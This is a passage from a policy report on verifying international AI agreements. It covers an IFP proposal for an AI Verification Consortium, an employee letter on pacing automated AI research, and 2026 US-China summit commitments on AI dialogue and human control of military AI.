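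The developers also lack clear instructions about which claims their tools should verify. Amodo says that some tools suit only one kind of claim, such as that a site does no training or that it runs a particular approved model. Engineers therefore need governments and companies to say which claims matter most, but governments may be reluctant to choose a rule before they know whether anyone can check it.

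Some of the pressure to solve this problem has come from inside the AI industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter about AI systems that carry out AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. IFP criticises the letter for giving no specific justification for its claims and for wording that could cover many different policies, but agrees that governments should prepare.

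No organisation is responsible for having verification technology ready in time for a treaty. IFP therefore recommends an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would decide which claims to verify and by when, fund technical teams, provide shared hardware for testing and advise diplomats. IFP also recommends that two government research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, start verification programmes, because the work is too far from being profitable for companies to fund it alone.

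### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made some commitments on AI, but none of those announced by late November 2026 limited training or let either side inspect the other's chips. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which it calls "super intelligence". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). VOA (2026) reported that the channel was still not operating in mid-November.

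The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". Only the first phrase would clearly cover a drone choosing a target.

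The Chinese account was less specific. The state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This was Xi's proposal, and it does not mention weapons. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* adds that the White House had not yet published its own account of the meeting. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

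Trump also said that he and Xi had agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, but he gave no details in the remarks it quotes.

Other subjects were on the agenda but led to no announced commitment. Before the summit, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). According to VOA, people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that officials also planned to discuss ways to manage misuse of AI.

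Meanwhile, competition over the supply chain continued. Days before the summit, the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains and stopping smuggling. Such cooperation could help with a chip register. But China opposes "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI, and China would need access to some of the same suppliers to verify American compliance.

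IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two presidents' next chance to discuss this was the G20 summit in Miami, planned for mid-December.
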